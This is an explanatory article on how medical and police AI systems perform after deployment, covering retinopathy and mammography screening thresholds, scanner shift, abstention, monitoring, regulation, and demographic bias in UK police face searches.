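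Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had trained the network on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold to keep its results accurate. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede and colleagues describe a conflict between the threshold and the image quality that clinics with limited resources can produce.

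A patient whose image the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses believed some of these patients had no sign of disease, and the nurses lost time retaking or editing images. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that her clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

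During the study, the researchers stopped automatically referring patients with ungradable images and instead had eye specialists review each of these images alongside the patient's medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary trip but gave work back to the specialists whose time the system was supposed to save.

Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported the system's accuracy for 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and specificity was almost the same (95.4% and 95.5%). The fieldwork ran alongside a performance study of this kind, so the system was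 probably both accurate and frustrating. The 2022 study excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph, and it did not test whether patients kept more of their sight.

### The eye system since then

The same system has since screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked its results for a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites against the judgement of three ophthalmologists. Among gradable images, sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system underestimated four severe cases but still referred every patient in the sample with severe disease. Because there were only 146 such patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. The sample also excluded images on which the three ophthalmologists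 could not agree, which were probably the harder ones.

The system still could not grade 20.9% of the Indian images for retinopathy, about the same share as in Thailand, while the ophthalmologists found only 13.1% ungradable. Brant and colleagues say that a hospital could in principle adjust the quality threshold, but the network would then have to diagnose from worse images.

Google now licenses the model to companies in India and Thailand, which aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years (Google, *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*). About one million of these should take place in Thailand (Nation Thailand, *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening*, 2025). By March 2026, the total number of screenings across India, Thailand and Australia had passed one million (Hassidim and Chou, *Google Research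 at The Check Up*, 2026).

Good results for one product are weak evidence that others will work well. In India, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several eye-screening systems and found that sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificity from 14% to 96%.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Swedish breast screening normally uses double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could safely replace some of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked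 suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening detected.

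| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and similar across ages and levels of breast density. It appeared for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that an earlier analysis of the trial found a 44% fall in radiologists' reading workload.

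Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The trial's goal was to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met this goal.

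The percentages also imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of some 75 to 80, yet only about 11 fewer cancers surfaced in the AI group over the following two years. Because women were assigned at random, groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones found with AI would have stayed hidden for more than two years. Some were probably dangerous tumours that doctors could now treat early. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, in which case treating them did her no good. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish the two. The interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts without a statistical test.

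### What a randomised trial adds to a benchmark

A benchmark compares a program's answers with the labels on stored images. It cannot show how a radiologist responds to the program's marks, or whether a single reader becomes careless when the program gives a low score. The Swedish trial measured how the software, the threshold and the radiologists together affected which cancers screening found. The trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the higher sensitivity.

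The trial also counted cancers that everyone had missed at screening. A benchmark whose labels come from radiologists would record those women as healthy. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) show the size of this effect in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They ran a Google system on stored mammograms from 115,973 British women. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers found at screening, and 54.1% when they included every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The first human reader scored 43.7% by the second measure. Long follow-up can thus correct the labels of a stored dataset, but stored images still cannot show how AI changes a doctor's decisions.

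### Other countries and scanners

The Swedish result applies most directly to one version of one program, in Swedish screening centres with experienced radiologists. Screening with AI also found more cancers in Germany and Denmark. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 after AI was introduced, and false positives fell. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences may explain part of these gains.

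A threshold may transfer badly even when the program still ranks patients well. After their work on stored images, Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system live at 12 London screening sites, without using its results in anyone's care. They had set the threshold using mammograms from around 2016, and the live test took place in 2023. At the two services that ran the sites, the system flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women to be recalled for further tests, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUROC for each breast was 0.98, the same as on the old images. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

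The type of scanner also affects the results. In the stored British images, the system recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer model of one manufacturer's scanner, compared with 6.3% for the older model. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger problem with a commercial program that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers ran it on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. They first chose the single threshold that worked best overall, a score of 23, and then the best threshold for each scanner.

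| Scanner | Flagged at the common threshold | Cancers missed at the common threshold | Best threshold for this scanner | Cancers missed at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8 of 33 |

The cancers in the table are those that radiologists had found at screening. Separate thresholds cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the program still missed almost a quarter of the cancers on Philips images. This estimate is optimistic because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to test them. An executive at the company that makes the program told them that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners. Blum and colleagues suggest that screening services may have to stop using AI on some machines.

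There is less evidence on whether AI-supported screening works equally well for different populations. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, but the results for women of mixed ethnicity and for those in the most deprived areas were inconclusive because these groups had so few cancers. A British trial called EDITH will compare several AI tools across 30 sites, according to MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*. It should provide more evidence about transfer than another trial of a single product could.

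### Abstention, or declining to answer

The rejection of photographs in Thailand is an example of abstention, in which a model gives no answer and leaves the case to someone else. In the textbook version, the model answers only if its confidence, usually the highest probability it assigns to any label, reaches a threshold t. Raising t lowers coverage, the share of cases that the model answers. If more confident answers are more often right, raising t also increases accuracy on the cases the model still answers.

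The best threshold depends on what a refusal costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost r. Answering with confidence c has an expected cost of 1 − c, so the model should answer only when

1 − c ≤ r, or equivalently c ≥ 1 − r

If one wrong answer does as much harm as 20 unnecessary referrals, then r = 1/20 and the model should answer only when it is at least 95% confident. Google's eye system uses one model to judge whether the image is good enough and another to make the diagnosis, but its quality threshold involves the same trade-off.

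This calculation explains much of the difference between the Thai clinics and European breast screening. A refusal in Thailand meant a journey for the patient and perhaps the loss of a day's pay. In the workflow that Kelly and colleagues propose for Britain, a mammogram that the AI cannot process goes to a second radiologist, as it would have done anyway, and the woman need not know. The Swedish program did not make the final decision on any mammogram, and a high score only added another reader. A developer can therefore use a cautious model where a good fallback exists, but the same caution may do harm where specialists are scarce and people most want the technology.

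### Why confidence misleads under shift

The rule above works only if the model is calibrated, and a shift in the data can break its calibration. If a network uses the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to turn a score s into a probability, a score of 3 gives 95.3%. If a new scanner produces images with stronger contrast, and this doubles every feature that the final layer adds up, the score becomes 6 and the probability 99.8%, though the image contains no more evidence of disease. A scanner with weak contrast would lower the score and make an obvious tumour look doubtful.

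The program's score is supposed to reflect how likely a mammogram is to contain a cancer. In the Swiss data, the median score was 75 for cancers that radiologists found on Siemens images and 28 for those on Philips images. The Philips cancers do not seem to have been much harder to see, since radiologists working without AI caught 94% of the cancers in women screened on that machine. If a hospital had let the program clear every mammogram that scored below 23, it would have sent home 12 of the 33 women with these cancers, and the low scores would not have indicated a problem.

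A separate quality check can catch a dark or blurred photograph, but it is less likely to catch a sharp, well-lit one from an unfamiliar camera. In experiments, equally good eye-disease networks trained with different random seeds could differ in their calibration on images from a new camera.

### How declining cases can widen gaps between groups

In the Indian sample, the system could not grade 32.5% of images from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest this is because older people more often have cloudy lenses or pupils that do not open wide enough. The share of ungradable images was slightly higher for men than for women (22.2% against 19.5%).

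If a third of the patients with ungradable images never reached the specialist, about 108 of every 1,000 older patients would go without a diagnosis, compared with 50 of every 1,000 younger ones. The usual accuracy figures would not show this difference, because Brant and colleagues calculated sensitivity and specificity on gradable images only, which left out the patients the system turned away. A fair comparison between groups needs the error rates, the share of patients turned away, and what happened to those patients.

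Eye drops that widen the pupil partly solve the problem of ungradable images. In a study summarised by the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023), 45% of 1,052 patients needed the drops, and 91.7% of patients had gradable images once staff had used them. Older patients were still more likely to have ungradable images. The Indian clinics already gave drops when the first photographs failed.

When a network declines to answer cases it is unsure about, its remaining answers can also become less accurate for one group. Imagine a network that relies too much on backgrounds and classifies 100 photos of waterbirds on land. It gets 60 right, mostly with low confidence because the background suggests a land bird, and 40 wrong, mostly with high confidence. If it declines the least confident cases, it might drop 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones. That leaves 15 right and 30 wrong, so accuracy on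 the group falls from 60% to 33%. The same confidence threshold would raise accuracy for waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct answer. A collapsed-lung detector that relies on chest drains could similarly become less accurate for patients without drains.

### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital can see some changes at once by counting the images the system rejects, plotting the scores for each scanner, and comparing the AI's recall rate with the radiologists'. Kelly and colleagues relied mainly on recall rates when they reset the London threshold, because the cancer results were years away. British women have a mammogram every three years, so the researchers' stored dataset needed 39 months of follow-up to include cancers found at the next round.

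Even the cancers that doctors confirm quickly are too few for close monitoring. The London system read 3,678 mammograms before the threshold changed. At the study's overall cancer rate, screening would have found cancer in about 29 of them. If the system's true sensitivity to these cancers were 90%, chance alone could move the measured value by about 11 percentage points in either direction. A recall rate of 12% on the same mammograms is uncertain by only about one point. But the recall rate doesn't show whether the system is missing more cancers, and it can change because the patients have changed. In London it varied considerably from week to week, for both the radiologists and the AI.

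Labels are also systematically missing for women whom the system clears, because they usually get no further tests. Women it flags do get tested, so a hospital learns about false alarms long before it learns about misses. One remedy is to have experts check a random sample of the cleared cases. In an evaluation of automated eye screening in England, people reviewed a random 10% of negative results, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Treatment can also distort labels. If an alarm such as one from Epic's sepsis score leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the alarm may look false afterwards.

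The partners behind Google's eye system sampled about 400 images each quarter and had three ophthalmologists grade each image. At the rate of severe disease in the Indian sample, each quarter's sample would include about 13 severe cases, so a moderate drop in sensitivity could take years to detect. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that such checks are costly but want every company to publish them. They believe theirs was the first large report of this kind for an approved eye-screening AI. It appeared in 2025, seven years after the first such product reached the American market.

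Monitoring has to restart when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that companies regularly update approved mammography programs. A new version may need a different threshold even if it is better on average, and the Swedish trial tested only one version.

### What American regulators require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical AI products companies may sell in the United States. For the trial that supported the first eye-screening AI, it set a benchmark of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The FDA still has no general rule requiring external validation, though its reviewers can ask for it.

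The FDA's broadest statement on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025 that covers a product's whole life from design to use. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, it recommends that developers validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and watch for drift after sale. Such guidance does not bind companies, though a developer that ignores it risks a slower review. The FDA put the final version on its list of planned documents, but the text was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen's *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (2026).

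The FDA has finished its guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In such a plan, a developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A developer that had foreseen the need could use a plan to retrain a network for a new scanner, or perhaps to reset a threshold as the London researchers did.

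### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further, because its duties for high-risk systems are binding law. Most diagnostic AI falls into this category, as do many systems for police and courts. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the geographical and functional setting. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. A mammography program developed with few images from Philips scanners would be hard to defend under this article if it were sold for use on those scanners.

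Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The developer must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, which seem to include bad lighting in a clinic.

Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups, and neither explicitly requires developers to test at an outside hospital. Technical standards and regulators will have to define "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative". An amendment in 2026 allowed more time for this by postponing the high-risk duties. Those for listed uses, including many in policing and the courts, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical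 devices, from 2 August 2028. Until then, the EU's older medical-device rules govern systems like Google's. These rules already require manufacturers to evaluate a device clinically and monitor it after sale, but they were not written with distribution shift in mind.

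## Face searches by police: one threshold, different error rates

If the threshold in a police face search is too low, detectives see photographs of innocent people, just as too low a threshold in breast screening sends healthy women for more tests. British forces use software to search about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody, and it returns wrong faces far more often for some groups than for others. In 2024 police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce this difference, but they reversed the change a month later because searches were producing fewer leads.

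### How a face search works

A face recognition network turns a photograph of a face into a vector, a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar vectors. FaceNet, which Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin of Google described in 2015, used 128 numbers per face. It learned from sets of three photographs: one of a person (a), another of the same person (p) and one of somebody else (n). The loss for each set was

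max(0, d(a, p)² − d(a, n)² + m)

where d is the distance between two vectors and m is a fixed margin. Training therefore pulls a person's photographs together and pushes strangers away. The finished network can compare people who were not in its training data, which is what police need. Commercial systems differ in their details, but most work in a similar way.

A search then has three steps.

1. The software computes a vector for every photograph in the database and another for the probe image, the picture of the unknown person.
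2. It gives each stored photograph a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (u · v)/(‖u‖ × ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
3. It ranks the stored photographs by score and returns the highest, leaving out any that score below the threshold.

Without a threshold, every search returns a face. Someone always ranks first even when the right person is absent, as CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology: Wrong Match Jails a Grandmother* (2026) points out. (CaraComp sells face-comparison software.)

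Evaluators therefore measure two kinds of search separately. When the database does contain the person in the probe image, they count how often the search returns that person, which gives the true positive identification rate. When it does not, any face the search returns is wrong, and they calculate

false positive identification rate = searches for absent people that return at least one face ÷ all searches for absent people

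This rate is measured per search, not per comparison, so it rises with the size of the database. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability f of passing the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, a search of N photographs has a false positive rate of 1 − (1 − f)^N. If f is one in a million, the rate is 16% for 180,000 photographs and practically 100% for 19 million.

### Why one threshold gives unequal errors

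One threshold gives every group the same false positive rate only if strangers' scores have the same distribution in every group. Suppose a network places Black women's vectors closer together than white women's. Suppose also that when the person searched for is not in the database, the highest score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a mean of 0.65 for white women and 0.73 for Black women. These numbers are invented, but they roughly reproduce the results of the British test described below.

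| Threshold | False positive rate, white women | False positive rate, Black women | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 15.9% | 72.6% | 57 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 2.3% | 34.5% | 32 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 0.13% | 8.1% | 8 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 0.03 | 1,200 |

Raising the threshold reduces the rate of false matches for both groups and the difference between the two rates, but it increases their ratio, because the far end of a bell curve thins out very quickly. The ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to how many people a system wrongly picks out.

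Separate thresholds for each group would be even harder to use in police searches than in hospitals. Black women would need a threshold of 0.88 to have the same error rate that white women have at 0.80, but to apply it, police would have to guess an unknown person's race and sex from a picture that may be blurred. With the stricter threshold, searches would also miss more of the Black women who are in the database.

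### Gender Shades, NIST and the causes of the difference

Public concern about such differences grew after *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The test used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, so the study could not show whether police searches had the same problem.

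In 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100 between groups. On good-quality photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had more false positives than men. But some of the algorithms for searching databases had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so such differences are not inevitable.

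*Facial recognition technology: 291,341 UK police searches* (CaraComp, 2026) cites a more recent comparison from the Federation of American Scientists. With the top-performing system of March 2025, women from West Africa who were older than 65 had a false positive rate 358 times that of men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. These are two narrow groups at opposite extremes, and a very accurate system can have a large ratio while making few errors, as in the last row of the table above. Still, the comparison shows that better overall accuracy has not made the false positive rates equal.

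Under-representation in the training data is a likely cause. If a network sees few Black women in training, it will rarely be penalized for giving two of them similar vectors. NIST found that several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. This suggests that the faces in the training data matter, but NIST could not test this directly because it did not have the developers' training data.

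Poor images are a second cause, though they seem to matter more for missed matches. An underexposed photograph of a dark-skinned person loses detail, which lowers its match score against another picture of the same person. The difference in false positives appears even in good photographs, so better cameras would not remove it. But poor images are common in police work. Scottish inspectors found a "sizeable portion" of the custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2*.

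### Testing the Police National Database

The Police National Database combines records from all 43 forces in England and Wales and several other agencies. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the independent test says that forces make about 25,000 face searches a month, using pictures from sources such as CCTV, phones, doorbells and social media. For these searches, the forces use version 5.5 of a program from Cognitec. The government published the full test results in December 2025 as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

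The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies, with some police cadets under 18. Each volunteer had posed for custody-style pictures, phone and camera pictures indoors and outdoors, and selfies. The test database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own custody-style picture in the database and 3,914 without it.

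With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The program also told a pair of identical twins apart. Its error rates differed between groups when the person searched for was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, or 0.4, 40 and 55 false results per 1,000 searches. The next table gives the same conversion for smaller groups.

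| Per 1,000 searches | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False results, white women | 149 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False results, white men | 84 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False results, Asian women | 480 | 209 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| False results, Asian men | 386 | 158 | 53 | 4 | 0 |
| False results, Black women | 716 | 385 | 99 | 12 | 0 |
| False results, Black men | 268 | 62 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
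| Right person found, all groups | 998 | 995 | 990 | 974 | 919 |

The average for Black subjects combines very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). A general shortage of Black faces in the training data would not explain this difference, though a shortage of Black women's faces might. Age groups also differed at the same threshold, with a rate of 0.1% for people aged 42 and over and between 2.2% and 5.2% for the younger groups.

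The difference between white subjects and the others is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. The standard error of the rate for white subjects is as large as the rate itself, as would be expected if just one of the 168 white volunteers had produced all the false results for that group. The common claim that the system is 100 times more likely to return a wrong face for Asian people than for white people is therefore based on very few errors.

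At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the groups differed instead in how often the program missed a match. It found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. Among Black men, it found only 83.0%.

A larger share of results are wrong when few of the people police search for are in the database, as with a test for a rare disease. Suppose one in ten is in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, 1,000 searches for Black women would produce about 99 right results and 89 wrong ones, so nearly half would be wrong. For white women, about 1 result in 100 would be wrong. If half the people were in the database, about 9% of the results for Black women would be wrong.

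### From the test to real searches

These rates do not apply directly to the national database. The test photographs were sharp, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart, whereas a CCTV still may show a small, blurred face from above. This difference between the test and real use is a distribution shift. The laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores and that police may have to adjust the threshold for it. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, so every search has more chances to find a lookalike.

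The make-up of the database has the opposite effect. A false match usually has the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe image. In the test, searches for white men and for Black women each covered about 30,000 photographs of the person's own group. The arrest figures that the laboratory cites include 68 white men for every Black woman. If the national database is similar, a search for a white man there has far more potential lookalikes than a search for a Black woman, so the difference in false positive rates is probably smaller than in the test.

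A false match harms the person in the database who might become a suspect, not the person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated who would be the top-ranked wrong candidate if the people in the probe images had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested. With a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 1% of the people searched for but 9% of these wrong candidates, while white men would be 69% of the people searched for but 29% of the wrong candidates. Part of this difference arises because the groups in the test database were the same size. Even without a threshold, white men were only 47% of the wrong candidates. The laboratory also found that the choice of people to search for could affect the mix of wrong candidates more than the program's bias did.

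### The threshold that police had reversed

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to show that the laboratory's review reached police chiefs in September 2024, more than a year before the public learned of it. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which it said greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

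These percentages do not show how many useful leads the police lost, because they combine right and wrong results. Suppose the higher threshold behaved like 0.90 in the test and police pictures were as good as the test photographs. Then almost all of the remaining 14% would be right, and about 15% of the people police looked for would be in the database. Searches for those people would account for only 15 of the 56 percentage points at the old threshold, and the other 41 would be searches that returned only wrong faces. But right matches score lower on poor pictures, so the higher threshold may also have removed many good leads. Police would need to check a sample of the lost results to find out.

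The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office said that, at the operational setting, the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches when the database contains them. In the laboratory's test, that rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, and the differences between groups are large at those thresholds.

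The Home Office said the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances". It said that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every possible match, that police must find other evidence before acting, and that it had reissued the training and bought a new algorithm. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the problem earlier, despite regular meetings.

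### The replacement algorithm

The new algorithm comes from Idemia. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) says it can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups. In the same laboratory's test, the algorithm found the right person every time and returned no false positives for any group over a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

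If that test had about as many searches as the first one, each of the six groups would have had several hundred searches for absent people. Finding no errors in 600 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.5%, so the result does not prove that the groups are equal. The result is still far better than the old program's 9.9% for Black women at a setting that found 99% of the right people. Police may have been able to get some of this improvement without changing supplier. The national database was using version 5.5 of the Cognitec software when 5.9 was current. Cognitec says its upgrades greatly reduced bias, but Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the company without giving test results for the newer version.

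A fairer algorithm helps only if police use it at a fair threshold. In a March 2026 letter to the Home Secretary, *Facial Recognition Technology*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether forces would have to stay within the settings that showed no significant bias. The committee also inferred that police outside a pilot were still using the old algorithm. In November the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

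The inspectorate also found no comprehensive law governing the technology. A week earlier, the Home Office had announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### From a wrong match to a wrongful arrest

In February 2026 the Guardian reported that a facial recognition error had led British police to arrest an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away. The campaign group Liberty told the Joint Committee about allegations of wrongful arrest, including this case. Three American lawsuits show more clearly how a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

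The city of Fargo, North Dakota, faces a lawsuit over the arrest of a Tennessee grandmother after a face search linked her to bank thefts in a state she says she had never visited. She spent six months in jail.

In Florida, police arrested a Fort Myers man named Dillon at his home and accused him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, about 300 miles away. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the application for the arrest warrant left out the poor quality of the probe image, the differences between his appearance and the suspect's, and a search of number-plate records indicating that his vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the incident. A court has yet to decide these claims.

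The third case is from Florence, Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found good reason to believe that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

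The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide it. The detective denies wrongdoing, and a district judge's decision does not bind other courts. The ruling also adds little to what police policy already required. Osorio's complaint says that the Florence department's own rules treat a match only as a lead. A template policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) likewise states that the technology does not by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. After the ruling, however, an officer who ignores this limit may have to pay damages.

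In all three cases the software proposed the wrong person, but that alone could not have put anyone in jail. A program that ranks faces by similarity will sometimes rank an innocent lookalike first, even if it works exactly as its makers intended. It became an arrest because, if the plaintiffs are right, police did not look for evidence that would have cleared the person, or had it and did not use it. A rough formula separates the steps:

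wrongful arrests = searches for absent people × false positive identification rate × share of wrong faces the operator accepts × share of those the investigator acts on

Suppose that police make 10,000 such searches for Black women and 10,000 for white women, with the test's error rates at a threshold of 0.80. Suppose also that operators accept one wrong face in 20, and that investigators arrest one in ten of the people operators refer to them. For Black women, the searches return 990 wrong faces, so the expected number of wrongful arrests is 990 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 5. For white women, it is 0.05. Human checks stop 99.5% of the errors in both groups, but Black women still face about 100 times the risk of wrongful arrest.

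### Why arrest counts cannot give an error rate

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. British police forces had reported none from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, although they had made more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. Dividing either number of arrests by the number of searches would not give an error rate.

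A case becomes known only if someone discovers the error. A suspect may never learn that a face search started the investigation, and the British inspectors found that police did not always log their searches. The count also leaves out people whom police question and release. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, says officers held him for 30 minutes after a live camera system misidentified him, but they did not arrest him.

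The choice of denominator matters just as much. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which mainly summarizes the Guardian's report on the inspection, also mentions a trial of live cameras in Western Australia that scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 arrests. A civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

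Researchers cannot tell how biased the software is from the race of the people wrongly arrested, because police do not search for all groups equally often. In 2025, 24% of the people South Wales officers chose for face checks on the street were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7% of the local population. Even a program with equal error rates would make more errors per resident among minorities. To measure the software's bias, researchers need controlled tests like the laboratory's, in which they know who is in every picture.

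### Does human review correct the errors?

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every result. The laboratory did not test those checks, but researchers have tested similar ones elsewhere. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people a short list of photographs selected by such software and asked them which, if any, showed the person they were looking for. Students were wrong about half the time with adult faces, and passport officers who used the software daily did no better. Specialist examiners' error rate was about 20 percentage points lower, so selection and training can help, but not enough to make a visual check reliable.

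Reviewers have a harder job than telling two random strangers apart, because the software has already picked the most similar faces from millions. A larger database contains closer lookalikes. People also tend to be worse at recognising faces of races other than their own, so review by mostly white officers could widen the gap in error rates between groups.

An eyewitness may not provide an independent check either. In a brief in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, the ACLU (2024) argued that asking a witness to confirm a face from a search is inherently suggestive. If the software selected an innocent person because they look like the culprit, the witness may mistake them for the culprit for the same reason.

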